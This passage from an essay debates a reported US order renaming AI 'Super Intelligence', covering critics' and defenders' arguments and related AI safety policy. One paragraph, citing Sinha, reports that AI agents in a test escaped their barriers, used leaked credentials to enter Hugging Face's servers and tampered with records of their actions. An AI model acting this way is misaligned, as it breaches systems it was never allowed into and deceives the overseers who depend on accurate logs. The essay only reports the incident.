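Sammons could accept both results and still say that the intelligence is simulated. In some cases, though, the distinction makes no practical difference. A simulated calculation still gives the right sum, and a counterexample refutes a conjecture however the machine found it. No mathematical result can answer Sammons's objection if it is about consciousness or the soul. But if the objection is about ability, "merely mimics" is no longer a fair description of the best systems.

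That still does not make "super" a good name for AI in general. Outperforming experts at some tasks is an easy standard to meet, since pocket calculators have been better than everyone at arithmetic for half a century. The older sense of superintelligence requires doing better at nearly everything. According to Giella, Alexandr Wang of Meta recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon, which implies that companies had not built it yet.

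The larger problem is that the order covers far more than the strongest models. Renaming all aviation "supersonic flight" because some aircraft fly faster than sound would mislead people about gliders. An exaggerated name like "smartphone" may be harmless because people know their phones well. But someone who receives a letter saying that "the SI system" has flagged her benefit claim knows nothing about the software, and may be more reluctant to challenge it than if the letter had mentioned an automated filter. No one seems to have tested whether the name has this effect.

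Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, objects to both "artificial intelligence" and "super intelligence". Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that words like "intelligence", "learning" and "hallucination" lead people to think of software as a mind, and that this misdirects law and policy. Calling a chatbot's false statement a hallucination, for example, implies that the chatbot normally perceives the truth and has suffered a lapse. According to Sinha, the program is predicting plausible text whether the statement is true or false.

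That is a useful warning against trusting a chatbot because it sounds confident, but it doesn't show that the output is unreliable in every setting. Where people can check an answer, as with one of Wagner's counterexamples, it doesn't matter how the program arrived at it. For Sinha's purposes, the best label would probably describe the job a system does, such as sorting claims or predicting text. "Super Intelligence" tells the public even less than "artificial intelligence" did about what a given program is for.

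### Renaming in place of regulation

On the day of the UN speech, TechRadar's *Trump wants to rename Artificial Intelligence ‘Super Intelligence’* argued in its full headline that Trump's "real message" was that he did not want to regulate AI. Novak made a similar complaint that week. In October, Eric Hal Schwartz wrote in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* that Washington was pretending that "a terminology change is a technological strategy".

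These critics do not all want the same policy. Novak thinks Trump should have used Xi's visit to work out safeguards with China and the heads of AI companies. Alex Cranz, in The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026), thinks the talk of runaway machines is part of the distraction. Cranz argues that people who profit from AI have spent three years directing attention to AI's future and away from the problems it causes now, and that a model breaking out of its test environment is "not the actual danger of AI today".

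Cranz is right that a grand name draws attention to the future, but the example is badly chosen. Sinha recounts that AI agents in a test had already got past their barriers, used leaked credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers, and tampered with records of their actions. Sinha dislikes metaphors such as "rogue agency" for this, but does not deny that it happened. A government can have both kinds of problem at once, and giving them one name does not help it decide which to deal with first.

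The administration did make policy on AI safety in the same months. On June 2, Trump signed an order that told agencies to strengthen their defenses against advanced AI and set up a voluntary system for companies to show the government their frontier models before release. The Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford, notes that the order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement. On September 29, the day of the renaming, six companies signed the voluntary accord on frontier models, and Trump backed building more data centers, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). In October he set up the Super Intelligence Force, whose work, according to TechRadar, will include cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches.

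So the renaming did not replace all safety policy. The critics have a stronger case for a narrower claim, that none of these measures forces a developer to test a model or hold back a dangerous one. A company may decline to show the government its model, and the accord's signers answer to their own boards. Whether that is a fault depends on one's view of binding rules, which Trump thinks would slow American companies and help China.

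The new name also probably did not displace binding rules. In May, four months before the renaming, Trump withdrew a more ambitious order without signing it, saying it "could've been a blocker" to American development, according to the Hoover Institution. His reasons had nothing to do with terminology, and he would most likely have refused binding rules in September even without the new name.

The critics' suspicion better fits an earlier renaming, in 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed the name of the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, interprets this as a turn away from long-term risks and public accountability toward innovation and speed. The new name gave a clue to the body's job, because Lutnick had replaced "safety" with "innovation". "Super Intelligence"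 gives no such clue, and Trump opposed regulation just as much before he adopted the term as after.

### Vocabulary by decree

Hendrix grants that there are more important things to worry about than the administration's attempt to impose its vocabulary on everybody else. He still takes the campaign seriously because Trump kept returning to the idea for more than a year, wrote it into an order and got industry leaders to go along.

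Governments often prescribe words, and much of this is harmless. Agencies have style guides, and a tax office needs its employees to use the same word for "income". The law also gives a president wide control over official language. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. The order is therefore an ordinary use of authority within the executive branch, but style guides are normally meant to make documents clearer, and this order makes some documents less clear.

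The worry is about people outside the government. Salon's *Tech leaders embrace Trump's "super intelligence" as he calls critics "the enemy"* (2026) presents Trump's threat of October 8 as a new tactic by AI's champions against people who do not welcome the technology. This conflates those people with everyone who says "AI", many of whom are enthusiastic about it. By Trump's rule, Google, which sells AI and kept the old name in its results, would count as an enemy too. Trump's post demands obedience about a word. Hendrix's question is worth asking because a company or newspaper that complies over something so trivial may find it harder to refuse when the next demand is about a fact.

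Sammons goes further and sees "shades of *1984*" in the renaming. In George Orwell's novel, the rulers cut words out of the language so that people will eventually be unable to think forbidden thoughts. The comparison is too strong for a country where newspapers print "artificial intelligence" every day and the governor of California has ordered his agencies to keep the term. But the two are uncomfortably alike in one way, because if the federal meaning caught on, people who fear a machine beyond human control would lose the usual term for it. That would be a nuisance rather than censorship, since they could use another term, as Sanders and Casar have in effect done.

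Sammons also thinks it absurd that one man should rename a whole technology, though he credits one man, McCarthy, with coining the term "artificial intelligence." McCarthy had no power over other researchers, some of whom preferred a different term for years, and his term caught on because enough of them came to use it. Somebody always has to propose a name, so Thorne's question of whether technical labels should "depend on consensus or decree" is not quite a choice between the two. The important question is whether other people can reject the proposed name without being punished.

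### The case for the new name

The defenders first argue that "artificial" now suggests something fake to most people. Trump told the UN that the word "makes intelligence fake", and Schwartz (2026), in *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, sets this remark beside the order's claim that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when the term first came into use. Bezos's complaint about artificial sweetener makes the same point as Trump's remark. A name for the public has to work with the associations people have, even though dictionaries still give "made by people" as a meaning of "artificial". The defenders have a reasonable case here, since a proof found by a machine is not fake, but their case supports "machine intelligence" equally well, and that name does not exaggerate.

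Their critics also tend to forget that the old name was promotional. Sinha writes that McCarthy wanted funding and a way to distinguish his project from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which Norbert Wiener then dominated. Cranz calls "artificial intelligence" a term created for marketing and cites the reporter Cade Metz, who called the choice the field's "original sin". Anyone who objects to "Super Intelligence" because it is a sales pitch has to explain why the earlier sales pitch was acceptable. The best explanation is that the older term has lost most of its boastfulness over seventy years of use, so people can now call a bad chess program "AI" without sounding ridiculous.

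Defenders of the new name appeal to usage. Words do change their meaning, and a name that starts out wrong can become serviceable. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that cannot be cut, and physicists kept it after they learned to split atoms. "Computer" used to mean a person who did sums for a living. Sinha, following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, describes AI as a "family resemblance" concept, whose members overlap in various ways but share no single essential feature. If so, any name for the whole group is a convention, and Americans could agree on "Super Intelligence" as well as on anything else.

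They have not agreed on it, though. Few people use the name, so usage is a poor argument for it now, but would become a good one if the name spread. Even then, the older meaning would cause trouble that "atom" did not, because physicists were not already using "atom" for a second, more powerful kind of object.

Guy Zidkia defends the new term as a recognition of where AI is heading. But he gives Giella the older definition, an intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". Today's software does not meet that definition, so Zidkia is defending a forecast. Trump seemed to have something similar in mind when he said in December that the technology might sometimes be "too super". Neither remark would make much sense applied to simpler AI, such as a spam filter.

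The defenders' strongest argument is legal. Because the order uses the statutory definition, the new name doesn't change any company's legal duties, and anyone can look up what Super Intelligence covers. The fear that Trump has quietly changed the law is therefore unfounded. But using that definition also weakens his claim that the new name is more accurate, since "super" has to describe the least capable systems it covers as well as the best.

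People who fear superintelligence might also defend the name because it makes the stakes plain. Officials who say "Super Intelligence" every day would find it hard to claim later that nobody had warned them. No prominent AI safety researcher seems to have made this argument in public. Jason Blazakis comes closest in Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), which argues that Trump has entered a dispute about whether AI will end in utopia or disaster. Optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen expect increasingly powerful AI to bring abundance, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect that a superintelligence nobody knows how to control could kill everyone.

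Blazakis does not welcome the name, and safety researchers have good reason not to either. A warning has to distinguish dangerous systems from ordinary ones. If officials call a mail-sorting program "Super Intelligence", they will hear the term thousands of times without anything going wrong, and may pay less attention when a researcher uses it for a machine that nobody can switch off.
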